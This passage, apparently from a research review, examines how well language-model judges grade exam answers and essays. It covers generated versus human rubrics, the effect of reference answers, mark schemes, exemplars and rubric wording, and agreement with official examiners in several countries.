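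1. A model sees a pair, with the preferred answer marked, and proposes two to six criteria that the preferred answer meets more fully. The system collects these in a shared bank.
2. A small neural network learns which criteria are relevant to which requests, and the system learns how much each criterion should count in general.
3. The system finds pairs that it still gets wrong or only narrowly right. For each one, a model writes another answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one, and the system draws new criteria from these cases.
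4. The system removes criteria that are redundant, rarely used or unimportant, and repeats the process for three rounds.

To choose between answers A and B, the judge compares them on up to six criteria from the bank. Let *a* be a criterion's relevance to the request, *w* its general importance and *z* the judge's verdict. If A passes and B fails, that adds 1 to *z*, and if A is the better of the two on that criterion, that adds another 0.25. The signs reverse if B does better. The system chooses A if

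Σ(*a* × *w* × *z*) > 0.

Suppose only two criteria count, with *a* × *w* equal to 0.6 and 0.3. Both answers pass the first, but A is slightly better, so *z* is 0.25. Only B passes the second, so *z* is −1.25. The total is 0.15 − 0.375 = −0.225, so the system chooses B.

On RubricBench, this system scored 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics. It scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with four other judges, without retraining. Generated criteria can predict which answer people prefer about as well as human-written ones.

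The two approaches disagreed, however, about which answer was better on 27% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. In one, a user wanted a personal statement polished. The learned criteria favoured a tidy list of suggestions, while the human rubric correctly required a revised statement. In another, the human rubric rewarded a long email that included things the user hadn't asked for, while the learned criteria correctly favoured the short one. Human rubrics still did better on safety, with 92.5% against 83.8% for the learned criteria.

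The learned criteria also may not capture quality in each subject. Coding and science make up nearly half of RubricBench, but the researchers counted coding or science criteria in only 34 of 45,693 selections. The system still chose the better answer in more than 82% of the coding and science pairs, mostly using criteria about general quality, conversation, safety or following instructions. Even with just one criterion per request, its overall accuracy was 81.5%. One possible explanation is that many of RubricBench's worse answers are longer or more polished, so a judge applying a criterion against unrequested material will often pick the right answer without checking whether either is correct. A history rubric that worked this way would miss important parts of what makes a history answer good, even if it predicted people's choices well.

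The system also had an advantage because its training preferences came from HelpSteer3, one of the collections Zhang and colleagues used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed pairs with overlapping text, but the system could still learn the general tastes of the people who had labelled part of the test. The human rubric writers had only the request to work from. On three benchmarks without RubricBench's emphasis on misleading pairs, the system averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge with no rubric.

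### Improving a rubric without human preferences

An examining body is unlikely to have tens of thousands of paired essays with a recorded preference. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a method that doesn't need them. It relies on the assumption that a strong model usually answers better than a weak one. In their experiments, GPT-5.1 provided five strong answers to each task, and Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, provided three weak ones. For each criterion, they calculated

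edge = share of strong answers that pass − share of weak answers that pass.

If four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers pass a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. A negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

The method first has GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average edge. It then adds criteria from four sources: the rejected drafts, task requirements the rubric missed, faults the rubric might overlook in deliberately bad answers, and omissions from an answer written to satisfy the whole rubric. Finally, it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could pass. Tkachenko and colleagues ran the last two stages twice.

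One task was a question about a friend whose throat was swelling after eating peanuts. The first rubric included a criterion that the answer shouldn't describe over-the-counter medicine as adequate treatment. The criterion is sensible, but even an answer that said almost nothing would pass, so the method removed it.

Tkachenko and colleagues used each rubric to rank eight new answers to each task, and compared the ranking with one from an expert's rubric. The average correlation over four benchmarks, including HealthBench and PRBench, rose from 0.364 for the first rubric to 0.428 for the final one. Shen and colleagues' method scored 0.393, so the "9%" improvement that Tkachenko and colleagues report is a relative gain over that method, equal to 0.035 in correlation.

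A correlation of 0.428 means that the generated and expert rubrics often rank answers differently. The study doesn't measure how closely two experts' rubrics for the same task agree, which would limit how well any method could do. For HealthBench and PRBench, the method also received an expert's example answer or step-by-step reasoning, so those results aren't for a model working alone.

On RubricBench, the method scored 59.8%, counting only the half of the comparisons in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10. Because the scoring differed, this result can't be compared exactly with those of Zhang and colleagues, but there is no sign that the method closed the gap on RubricBench. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the method's rubrics.

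Relying on a weak model may be a particular problem for marking, because a criterion can separate GPT-5.1's answers from those of a small, old model and still be useless for deciding between a Level 3 and a Level 4 essay. This fits Skalnes and colleagues' finding that models' rubrics share more with physicians' on what makes an answer bad than on what a decent answer still lacks. An exam board could replace the strong and weak models' answers with real scripts from adjacent levels, which would bring the test much closer to the distinction examiners have to draw.

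In another experiment, Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare answers with an expert's and turn the differences into new criteria. These criteria required incidental details of the expert's answer, which would penalise other valid answers. Nagl's concern about law candidates who take a different but defensible path therefore applies to generated rubrics even when the reference answer is excellent.

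### Can a generated rubric replace public material?

Language models learn largely from public text, which presumably includes many mark schemes, band descriptors and tutors' websites. A generated rubric might therefore be a rough summary of that material, in which case there would be little point in looking it up.

RubricBench suggests that this is too optimistic. Its annotators wrote better criteria than the models did, without using any special documents. The models must already have learned many of the facts involved, such as that savings depend on the interest rate, but they didn't use this knowledge when deciding what to reward. They could also apply the human criteria once they had them. A model trained on a mark scheme may likewise fail to use it when asked for a rubric.

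Mark schemes also contain decisions that nobody can work out from subject knowledge. A model's training might cover the law that a Brazilian bar exam question tests, but the model could only reproduce the points for each step if it had seen the board's table. It would also have to match each rule to the right exam. A model trained on AQA's best-fit rule and IELTS's stricter one, along with outdated descriptors and tutors' advice, could blend them into a rubric that looks official but that no board uses.

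A generated rubric seems more likely to work as a substitute for general advice, which contains fewer of these decisions. A little evidence comes from finance, where *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares ways of generating rubrics by how closely their scores match those from experts' rubrics. Its own method, which uses guidance from experts, came closest on two of three benchmarks. On the third, it roughly tied with EvalAgent, which Wadhwa and colleagues designed to draw criteria from advice on the web. *FinAutoRubric* attributes the tie partly to the experts' rubrics, which list many facts that the questions don't ask for. Close agreement with an expert's rubric can therefore mean that a method has reproduced the rubric's faults.

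Showing a model official mark schemes for other questions might be a compromise, but the evidence is mixed. Dhole and Agichtein's generated rubrics gave scores closest to those from human rubrics when the model was given rubrics for similar questions, with correlations of up to 0.545. Tkachenko and colleagues saw no improvement from examples of experts' rubrics, and in *From Cases to Criteria*, Dhole and Agichtein's technique matched the human criteria less well than a prompt with no examples. Rubrics for other questions can show the right style and level of detail, but they don't specify what the new question requires.

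For a past paper, the published mark scheme is therefore the safer choice. For a new question, nobody outside the board has a specific scheme, so the realistic options are the general descriptors, a model's draft, or a combination. Researchers could test how much the model relies on memory by comparing its rubrics with the official schemes for papers published before and after its training data ends. If its rubrics for the older papers were much closer to the official schemes, its success on past papers would be a poor guide to how well it would do on next summer's exam.

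## How much does official marking material change the scores of exam answers?

The published mark scheme for a past paper is a safer choice than a tutor's criteria only if it improves the judge's marks. No published experiment seems to have compared an exam board's criteria with a tutor's on the same scripts, so the evidence comes from researchers who have removed, shortened or reworded marking material, or replaced it with material from another test. Their results help show which parts of the official material affect marks, and therefore what a tutor would need to get right.

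### Removing the criteria and the official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used questions from three Taiwanese national exams. A frontier model extracted each question's rubric from the published files. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then marked answers that the same two models had written, each judging at three levels of reasoning effort. For 12 of the questions, the judges marked with the full rubric, then with only the official answer, and then with neither.

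| | Full rubric | Official answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.628 |
| Rise in average score, as a share of full marks | – | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| Spread of marks between answers, relative to the full rubric | 100% | 114% | 68% |

Reliability here is the share of score variation that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. The spread is the median for the five questions whose answers clearly differed in quality.

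Removing the criteria made almost no difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. Without that answer, they agreed less and gave higher marks, by nearly half a mark on a six-mark question. The marks stayed as spread out as before on a mathematics question and one civics question, where the judges could work out the answer themselves. But on questions that they could only check against the official answer, the spread fell to 30–36% of its original size, so good and bad answers got similar marks.

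Lin concludes that the criteria are redundant once a judge has the official answer. This seems right for the short factual questions, but the study can't show it for essays. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks with no published answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with no guidance. The essays got nearly the same marks in every condition. No human marked them, so we can't tell whether they were equally good or the judges were unable to tell them apart.

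Removing the reference answer also raised scores on real students' answers. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) studied a practical computer vision exam that 570 students took at a Saudi university. Two people had graded every script. Teaching staff, rather than an exam board, wrote the marking material. With all of this material, Google's Flash-Lite model gave an average of 1.78 marks too few out of 35. Without the reference solution, it gave 3.30 too many, and its mean absolute error rose from 3.34 to 4.13 marks. Removing the grading guidelines or the item-by-item breakdown changed the error by at most 0.12 marks, though the model still had a rubric each time.

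Marking material can help LLM judges rank answers more accurately without reducing their average error. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Hiding both the reference solution and the marking scheme lowered the average correlation with human grades from 0.50 to 0.39 and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) from 0.41 to 0.33, but the mean absolute error stayed at about 2 points out of 7. The test favoured the marking scheme, however, because the researchers had planted errors in the solutions to match its deductions.

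### What if the reference answer is wrong?

A wrong reference answer can be much worse than none. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, collected 1,151 physics questions from textbooks and from the exam board OCR's GCSE and A-level papers. GPT-3.5, an old model that makes many mistakes, had answered them. Five judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked the answers with no solution, with the official one, and with a false one. A model made the false solutions by altering the official ones, for example by changing a sign or multiplying the result by ten. The table gives results for the average of the five judges' marks.

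| | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, as a share of the available marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |
| Rank correlation with human marks | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |
| QWK | 0.867 | 0.898 | 0.758 |

The official solution reduced the error by about a third, and the false solution more than doubled it. The official solution had some advantages in this test, because the three human markers also worked from it, without the full mark scheme, and the judges got stricter instructions whenever they had a solution.

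The individual mistakes help explain these results. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5's answer included the pressure of the water but not of the air above it, and all five judges gave it full marks when they did not have the official solution. It was one of 13 answers that every judge gave full marks and the humans gave zero. That number fell to two when the judges had the official solutions.

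The opposite mistake became slightly more common. The number of answers that got zero from all the judges but full marks from the humans rose from nine without solutions to 12 with them. In one case the solution was 9.4 yards, and the judges rejected 9.361. An official solution gives an answer but not how close other answers have to be or which other wordings are acceptable. Mark schemes often include this information, but the judges didn't have one.

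These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate an unofficial set of solutions would have to be. If a share *p* of the solutions is right and the rest are as wrong as the false ones in this study, the expected error is

0.083*p* + 0.316(1 − *p*).

This is below 0.127, the error with no solution, only if *p* is more than about 0.81. A competent tutor should easily exceed that on GCSE physics, but an answer key from a forum might not. Real mistakes would usually be less blatant than a factor-of-ten error, so the true threshold may be lower.

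A correct reference solution can make a judge's scores less accurate if the judge treats it as the only acceptable answer. In Habibullah and colleagues' study, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B under-marked by an average of 7.35 marks when given the reference solution, and removing the solution cut its mean absolute error by 3.12 marks. On a second exam, on machine learning, removing the solution increased the same model's error by 0.16. Anyone who adds a reference answer should therefore check that the judge still credits good answers that differ from it, which Nagl argues the law requires.

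### How much detail does an essay judge need?

For essays, a short summary of the official rubric can work almost as well as the full text. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test using the test's own 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary written by the researcher, or no rubric. For three of the models, both rubrics worked better than none. The full rubric's gain over the summary in QWK, a measure of agreement with the human raters, was either less than 0.01 or not statistically significant. The fourth model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave higher scores and agreed less with the human raters as the rubric got longer.

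The comparison was coarse because the dataset records each essay's score only as low, medium or high. Scores of 4 and 5 both count as high, so the comparison can't show whether a rubric helps a judge tell them apart. The summary also kept the qualities that earn marks under the official rubric, such as organisation and good examples, so the comparison tested the effect of length, not of who chose the criteria. QWK was only about 0.6 even with a rubric, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

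Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, cut the material further. Their short prompt gave only the scale and, where an essay needed several scores, the names of the qualities to score, such as "grammar". They compared it with a prompt containing the full rubric, using five open models on three sets of essays. On ASAP 2.0, a set of American school essays that each get one overall score, all five models did better with the full rubric. The other two sets, ELLIPSE (six scores per essay) and DREsS (three), contain essays by learners of English. On these, the short prompt did better in all but two cases, both on ELLIPSE.

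Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with one another. But a lower QWK may reflect greater severity and not a worse ranking, and their published figures are enough to separate the two effects. QWK equals Lin's coefficient, which depends on the correlation, the two standard deviations and the average bias, so the formula can be rearranged to find the correlation. For the best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, the short prompt on ASAP 2.0 gave a QWK of 0.533, standard deviations of 1.01 for the humans and 0.72 for the judge, and a bias of −0.39:

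*s*ₓᵧ = 0.533 × (1.01² + 0.72² + 0.39²) ÷ 2 = 0.451

*r* = 0.451 ÷ (1.01 × 0.72) = 0.62

The table repeats this calculation for each set of essays, averaging over the separate scores where a set has several. Each cell gives the result for the short prompt first, then the result for the full rubric.

| Essays | QWK | Average bias | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, one overall score | 0.533 → 0.601 | −0.39 → −0.05 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
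| ELLIPSE, six scores | 0.321 → 0.235 | −0.66 → −0.83 | 0.51 → 0.50 |
| DREsS, three scores | 0.414 → 0.394 | −0.19 → −0.34 | 0.47 → 0.47 |

The correlation hardly changes in any of the three. The full rubric mostly changed how severely the judge marked and how widely it spread its marks, which happened to bring it closer to the human raters on ASAP 2.0 and further from them on the other two. The calculation is approximate because it uses rounded averages, and it covers only one judge, but it suggests that the rubric's descriptions did little to help this judge identify the better essays.

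If so, someone with a sample of marked scripts could undo most of the harm from a short rubric by adjusting the judge's marks. Kucia and colleagues recommend this kind of correction. On ELLIPSE, where the judges were much too severe, five essays were usually enough to detect the bias, though measuring its size accurately would take more.

Some evidence also suggests that specific criteria are better than general ones. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), a study mainly about interviews, included a test on two essay questions from an older ASAP collection. Replacing the detailed rubric with a generic one lowered Llama 4's QWK from 0.638 to 0.561 on one question and from 0.663 to 0.543 on the other. This is probably the closest comparison to replacing a board's criteria with a tutor's general advice. However, the generic rubric was deliberately reduced, so it contained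 none of a tutor's insights or mistakes. The drop could also reflect a change in severity, as in the previous study.

### Criteria from a different test

Researchers have sometimes used one test's official criteria to mark another's essays. In *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring* (2024), Lee, Cai and colleagues marked TOEFL essays with criteria that ChatGPT had derived from the IELTS band descriptors. They followed researchers who had done the same in 2023, and chose IELTS because its descriptors were more detailed than TOEFL's.

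Lee and colleagues also tested how much the official rubric contributed to generated criteria. For the older ASAP essays, ChatGPT wrote criteria either with or without the rubric that the human raters had used. The average QWK was almost the same, but it varied more between questions without the rubric (a standard deviation of 0.066 instead of 0.044). QWK was much lower when the judge was given the names of the qualities but no scoring criteria. For this judge, Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, having some criteria mattered more than having official ones. The official rubric still seems to have prevented some poor results on individual questions, which matters to students who answer only one.

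*A Hybrid Approach to Zero-Shot Cross-Corpus Essay Scoring* (Chikake and Mihailov, 2026) later tested borrowed criteria, which did badly. A fairly small open model marked 198 ASAP 2.0 essays, with equal numbers at each score from 1 to 6. The borrowed criteria came from IELTS and the CEFR, a European scale of language ability.

| Criteria | QWK | Rank correlation | Scores the judge gave |
|---|---|---|---|
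| ASAP, first version | 0.474 | 0.70 | 2 to 5 |
| ASAP, second version | 0.449 | 0.67 | 2 to 6 |
| IELTS, coherence | 0.253 | 0.64 | 4 to 5 |
| CEFR, written production | 0.243 | 0.50 | 2 to 5 |
| IELTS, vocabulary | 0.210 | 0.50 | 4 to 5 |

Chikake and Mihailov conclude that a rubric should match the people taking the test. The QWKs support this, but the IELTS coherence criterion ranked the essays nearly as well as ASAP's own rubric. The main fault of the coherence criterion was that every essay got a 4 or a 5. The lowest IELTS bands describe people who can barely write in English, and few American school students fit that description. Each IELTS criterion also covers only one quality, while the ASAP rubric covers the whole essay. Some of the gap in QWK may therefore come from what the criteria measured or from how the researchers converted the scales.

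An LLM judge with the wrong official rubric can therefore rank answers sensibly but give them misleading marks. This is a realistic risk for a student who gives a chatbot last year's descriptors, or another exam board's, and treats the result as a predicted grade.

### Do exemplars teach a judge what quality looks like?

Exemplars can bring a judge's marks much closer to human marks without improving its ranking of the scripts. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on 55 physics scripts, each containing five short essays. Human markers used a scheme that listed course content and ideas to look for. The LLM judges marked with no scheme, with the scheme, and with the scheme plus five exemplars, which were human-marked scripts chosen to range from weak to strong.

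| | No scheme | Scheme | Scheme and exemplars | Human markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark out of 100 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Standard deviation | 11.0 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Mean absolute error | 13.42 | 12.86 | 3.16 | 6.84 |
| Rank correlation | 0.088 | −0.044 | 0.034 | 0.054 |

The last two human figures compare one marker with another, while the judges' figures compare their combined mark with the average of the five human markers.

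An error of 3.16 is less impressive than it looks next to the humans' 6.84, because the five human markers barely agreed about which scripts were better. Most of their differences cancel out in the average, which varies by only about three marks from script to script. By a rough calculation, giving every script the overall average mark would have produced an error of about 2.3. The judges learned from the exemplars what marks to expect, which was enough to produce a small error.

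The humans agreed so little with each other that the study couldn't have detected an improvement in ranking, so exemplars might still teach a judge about quality. The study also couldn't show whether the scheme helped. In the study of the older ASAP essays, removing three marked examples lowered QWK on one question from 0.663 to 0.503, but that doesn't show whether the examples had improved the judge's ranking or only its severity either.

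### Small changes in wording

Rewording an official rubric can change marks even when the rewording is meant to preserve the rubric's meaning. In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash mark ten essays from the Advanced Placement US History exam. The models marked the essays with the College Board's published rubric, with a version that emphasised what essays achieved, and with one that emphasised what they lacked.

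With the original wording, the judges matched the expert's score about 74% of the time. On average, marks were 0.2 above the human scores with the positive wording and 1.2 below them with the negative wording, which is a fifth of the 0-to-6 scale. Software rated all the versions as very similar in meaning, but it can miss an important difference in a short phrase. The test used only ten essays, and the judges may have seen them in training because the College Board publishes them with their scores. Even so, a study that rewrites rubrics from different sources into a common template would need to check that the rewriting hadn't caused a similar shift.

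An instruction that conflicts with the rubric can reduce accuracy far more. In one test, Habibullah and colleagues told judges to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score, and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly", although the rubric allowed partial credit. On the computer vision exam, the mean absolute error of 14 of the 17 open models rose to at least 8 marks out of 35, and three of them gave nearly every student zero. GPT-5.5 was less affected, with its error rising from 2.43 to 4.43.

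Replacing "harsh" with "fair" while keeping the two instructions about credit made little difference, so the harsh tone wasn't the main problem. Tutors' advice often contains similarly absolute rules, such as OneIELTS's claim that one weak criterion "caps" the score.

On the machine learning exam, the same instructions improved the marking of seven of the 17 models, mostly because those models had been too generous. An instruction that corrects how severely a judge marks one exam can therefore make its marks much worse on another.

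### One rubric or a more elaborate method?

More elaborate ways of applying a rubric don't seem to improve marks much. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods on four sets of open-ended answers that experts had graded, using five models as judges:

- giving the judge the whole rubric in one prompt
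- having a model write the judge's instructions
- giving the judge a list of items to check
- splitting the rubric into separate criteria
- using software called DSPy to optimise the prompt automatically

The single rubric reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points after the researchers made the different scales comparable. Splitting the criteria was consistently worse than simpler methods, and the automatic methods often added noise. A list of items sometimes helped with smaller models or with tasks that had many criteria.

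This is some evidence against sending each criterion to the judge separately, as Rao and Callison-Burch's software does. Separate requests might still suit a mark scheme with independent points, such as the Brazilian bar exam's. They seem riskier for a levels-based scheme, where the examiner must weigh several qualities together. Dev and colleagues tested answers written by AI systems, not exam scripts, so an exam board would need to repeat the comparison on its own papers.

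### Why might an answer help more than a description?

A reference answer can give a judge a fact it lacks. If a geography question asks which of two regions a map shows, the judge needs the correct answer, and careful reasoning about quality won't supply it. A level descriptor contains much less new information. Any recent model has already learned that a "well-organised" essay is better than a "disorganised" one. It still needs the standard for how well organised an essay must be for Level 4, and the descriptor doesn't specify that, which was Sadler's point about words like "thorough".

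If this explanation is right, a reference answer should matter less when the judge can work out the answer itself. Lin's mathematics question fits this, since its marks were just as spread out without the official answer. The physics results mostly fit too. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest error without solutions and gained the most from them (0.185 to 0.112), while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest and gained much less (0.092 to 0.070). Grok 4.1 is an exception, because its error without solutions was between those two but it gained the least. Stronger models may therefore need official solutions less for questions they can solve, but they will still need to know a board's decisions about what to accept.

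The explanation also predicts that descriptors should affect a judge's severity more than its ranking. The correlations implied by Kucia and colleagues' figures and the IELTS coherence criterion's ranking of American essays both fit this well. Reference answers should improve the ranking, and in physics they did, though only from 0.849 to 0.885.

Legal essays are a harder test because they need extended argument but also have right and wrong content. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) ran a mock Thai bar exam. Examiners trained by the Bar Council wrote the questions and model answers. The official grading regulation has eight levels, which combine the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning. Three judges marked 15 answers. The table shows how well they agreed, on a scale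 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Material | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|
| Regulation and model answer | 0.77 |
| Model answer only | 0.57 |
| Regulation only | 0.47 |

The model answer mattered more, even though these were essays. So the useful distinction may be between content that someone can write down in advance and quality that a marker has to judge, rather than between essays and short questions. The levels clearly mattered too, though they hardly did for Lin's factual questions. Part of their effect may have been to make marking stricter, since GPT-5.4 Pro's average mark rose by 0.87 out of 10 without them. With only 15 answers, the difference between 0.57 and 0.47 could easily be due to chance, and judges can agree with one another and still be wrong.

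A rival explanation for the weak effect of descriptors is that human marks for essays are less reliable and so harder for any judge to match. This almost certainly explains part of the result for the physics essays. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to use essays that several official examiners had marked consistently, and remove the content guidance and the level descriptors separately.

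The railways question would make a good test. Removing the word "sustained" from the specialist's wording should mainly change the average mark. Few students argue that towns grew first, so removing the sentence that credits this argument might barely change the average, but the students who do make it could each lose several marks.

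## How closely do judges given official criteria match official examiners?

An official mark scheme can improve an LLM judge's marks but still leave them some way from an examiner's. The seriousness of that gap depends on how much two examiners would differ on the same script, which can be a lot. In Estonia's upper secondary leaving exam, two examiners mark every essay without seeing each other's scores, and a third marks it if the scores differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third examiner in 2024, up from 5.5% of 7,220 the year before. Students appealed 96 of the 2024 marks, and 60% of those appeals raised the score, though students with an unluckily low mark are presumably the most likely to appeal.

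Agreement between university markers varies too. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of the compulsory units in a UK psychology degree. The two markers' scores correlated at 0.47 in one unit and 0.93 in another. A judge that correlates at 0.6 with one marker might therefore agree with that marker as closely as a second marker would in one unit, but much less closely in another.

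### Can a judge agree with examiners better than they agree with each other?

The best judges match examiners on GCSE answers. For *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) collected 32,534 answers to 328 questions in mock exams run by their company, Medly AI. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. The judges received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction to mark it, with their reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. They also had to read images of handwritten work, which made up 44% of the maths answers.

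Fox and colleagues averaged each judge's QWK with the two examiners and compared that average with the QWK between the examiners. The last column of the table gives a rough ceiling for a judge with no random error. This is the square root of the examiners' agreement with each other, the same calculation used earlier for the law professors.

| Subject | Answers | Best judge | Judge with examiners | Examiner with examiner | Difference (95% interval) | Rough ceiling |
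|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | 899 | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) | 0.81 |
| Maths | 6,013 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) | 0.92 |
| Sciences | 25,622 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) | 0.83 |

A judge can beat the human benchmark without being better than a good examiner, because random errors by both examiners lower their agreement with each other, while only one examiner's errors affect each comparison with the judge. Suppose one examiner's marks correlate at 0.95 with the marks that an ideal panel would give, another's at 0.60 and the judge's at 0.80. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their figures. The examiners then correlate at 0.57 with each other. The judge correlates at 0.76 with the first and 0.48 with the second, an average of 0.62, which beats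 the benchmark even though the first examiner is more accurate than the judge.

The English result rests on only eight questions. Fox and colleagues also picked the best model in each subject after seeing the results, which inflates the figures a little, although most models came close to the human benchmark or passed it. They don't mention a standardisation meeting for these papers. If the examiners didn't have one, they probably agreed less than a board's examiners would, which made the benchmark easier to beat. The questions imitate official GCSE papers, so the results are evidence more about mark schemes in the official style than about a board's own mark schemes.

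This is still the strongest result for LLM judges among the studies here. Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120, and the cheaper models were often about as good as the expensive ones. On the essays, the models differed mainly in severity. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two harshest.

### Essays in Estonia

Karjus and colleagues tested older models on 1,545 essays from a national trial exam in 2024. The official rubric has nine criteria, each worth up to three points, and the models scored each criterion in a separate request.

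| School year | Judge | Average bias (out of 27) | Mean absolute error | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 9 | GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9 | GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 12 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12 | GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

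Karjus and colleagues call these biases relatively small. That seems to understate the bias of GPT-4.1, which gave the older students about a third more points than the examiners did. Stronger instructions against leniency reduced its bias only to 4.27. With the same official rubric, one model graded the younger students much too severely and another graded them slightly too generously.

The "human range" in the last column can be wider than the gap between the two examiners' total scores. The researchers added up the lower of the two examiners' scores on each criterion to get the bottom of the range, and the higher scores to get the top. If one examiner gives 3 and 1 on two criteria and the other gives 1 and 3, both reach a total of 4, but the range runs from 2 to 6. A judge could then be two points away from both examiners and still count as within the range.

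Their other benchmark is too strict. On each criterion, they compare the judge's distance from the examiners' average with each examiner's distance from it, but each examiner's mark is part of that average and pulls it closer. If examiners' random errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the distance between an examiner and the pair's average has a standard deviation of *s*/√2, or 0.71*s*. For an equally good third examiner, it is √(*s*² + *s*²/2), or 1.22*s*. A judge as reliable as the examiners would therefore typically be 1.7 times as far from the average as they are. So the published comparisons don't show whether these judges were as good as a third examiner. A fairer test would compare the judge with each examiner separately, as Fox and colleagues did.

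### A geography question in Finland

Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs*, had GPT-4o mark all 1,016 Finnish-language answers to one question about three types of rainfall from Finland's matriculation exam. Each type was worth five points: one for naming it, up to three for explaining how it forms, and one for saying where it occurs. GPT-4o had passages from the textbook and the official guidelines, which include 24 keywords. It marked every answer five times, and the researchers used the most common mark.

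On the 0–15 scale, 75% of GPT-4o's marks were within two points of the official mark, and 22.7% matched exactly. The correlation was 0.87. The 75% is less impressive than it would be if official marks were spread evenly, because they cluster in the upper half of the scale. A judge that gave every student 11 would have been within two points 49% of the time.

GPT-4o also tended to mark lower-scoring answers too high and higher-scoring answers too low. It gave too high a mark to 83% of the answers that officially earned 6, and missed by at least three points on 45% of them. It gave too low a mark to 69% of the answers that earned 14. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra describe a two-point difference as comparable to ordinary variation between human markers, but they had only the final official marks, so they couldn't measure that variation for this question.

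They also report that translating the answers into English raised the share within two points from 75% to 85%. This is weak evidence that English helps, because they only re-marked the 254 answers that GPT-4o had missed by three points or more. The other answers kept their original marks, so the share could only rise or stay the same. Some large misses would also shrink on a second marking in any language. Marking all 1,016 answers in both languages would give a proper comparison.

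### School-leaving essays in Austria

The lowest figure for a school exam comes from Austria. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026) had four open models grade 101 exams, each containing two texts, using the national rubric. All four models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. One model gave nearly every exam the middle grade, and two often failed to return a usable answer, so most of the results come from Llama 3.3 70B.

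With the rubric but no graded examples, Llama matched 20.8% of the final grades, about the same as random guessing among five grades. The highest match rate, 32.8%, came from a prompt that also included graded texts and asked for step-by-step reasoning. That prompt's percentages all fit fractions of 58 exams, not 101, so the 32.8% is probably 19 matches out of 58. Its QWK was only 0.23, which suggests its misses were large. A prompt with one similar graded text matched slightly fewer grades (30.8%) but had a QWK of 0.48.

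Other problems probably lowered these figures. Officials had printed, redacted and rescanned the exams to protect students' privacy, and the judges treated some of the resulting scanning errors as the students' mistakes. A student also has to reach at least grade 4 in each main section, so marking one section slightly too harshly can fail the whole exam. Only one person had graded each exam, so nobody knows how often a second grader would have agreed.

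### A legal exam in Poland

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes about public contracts. People applying to join it take a written exam in which they decide a case and justify the decision. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models write answers and sent them to the official examining committee. GPT-4o then marked the same answers with criteria taken from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case.

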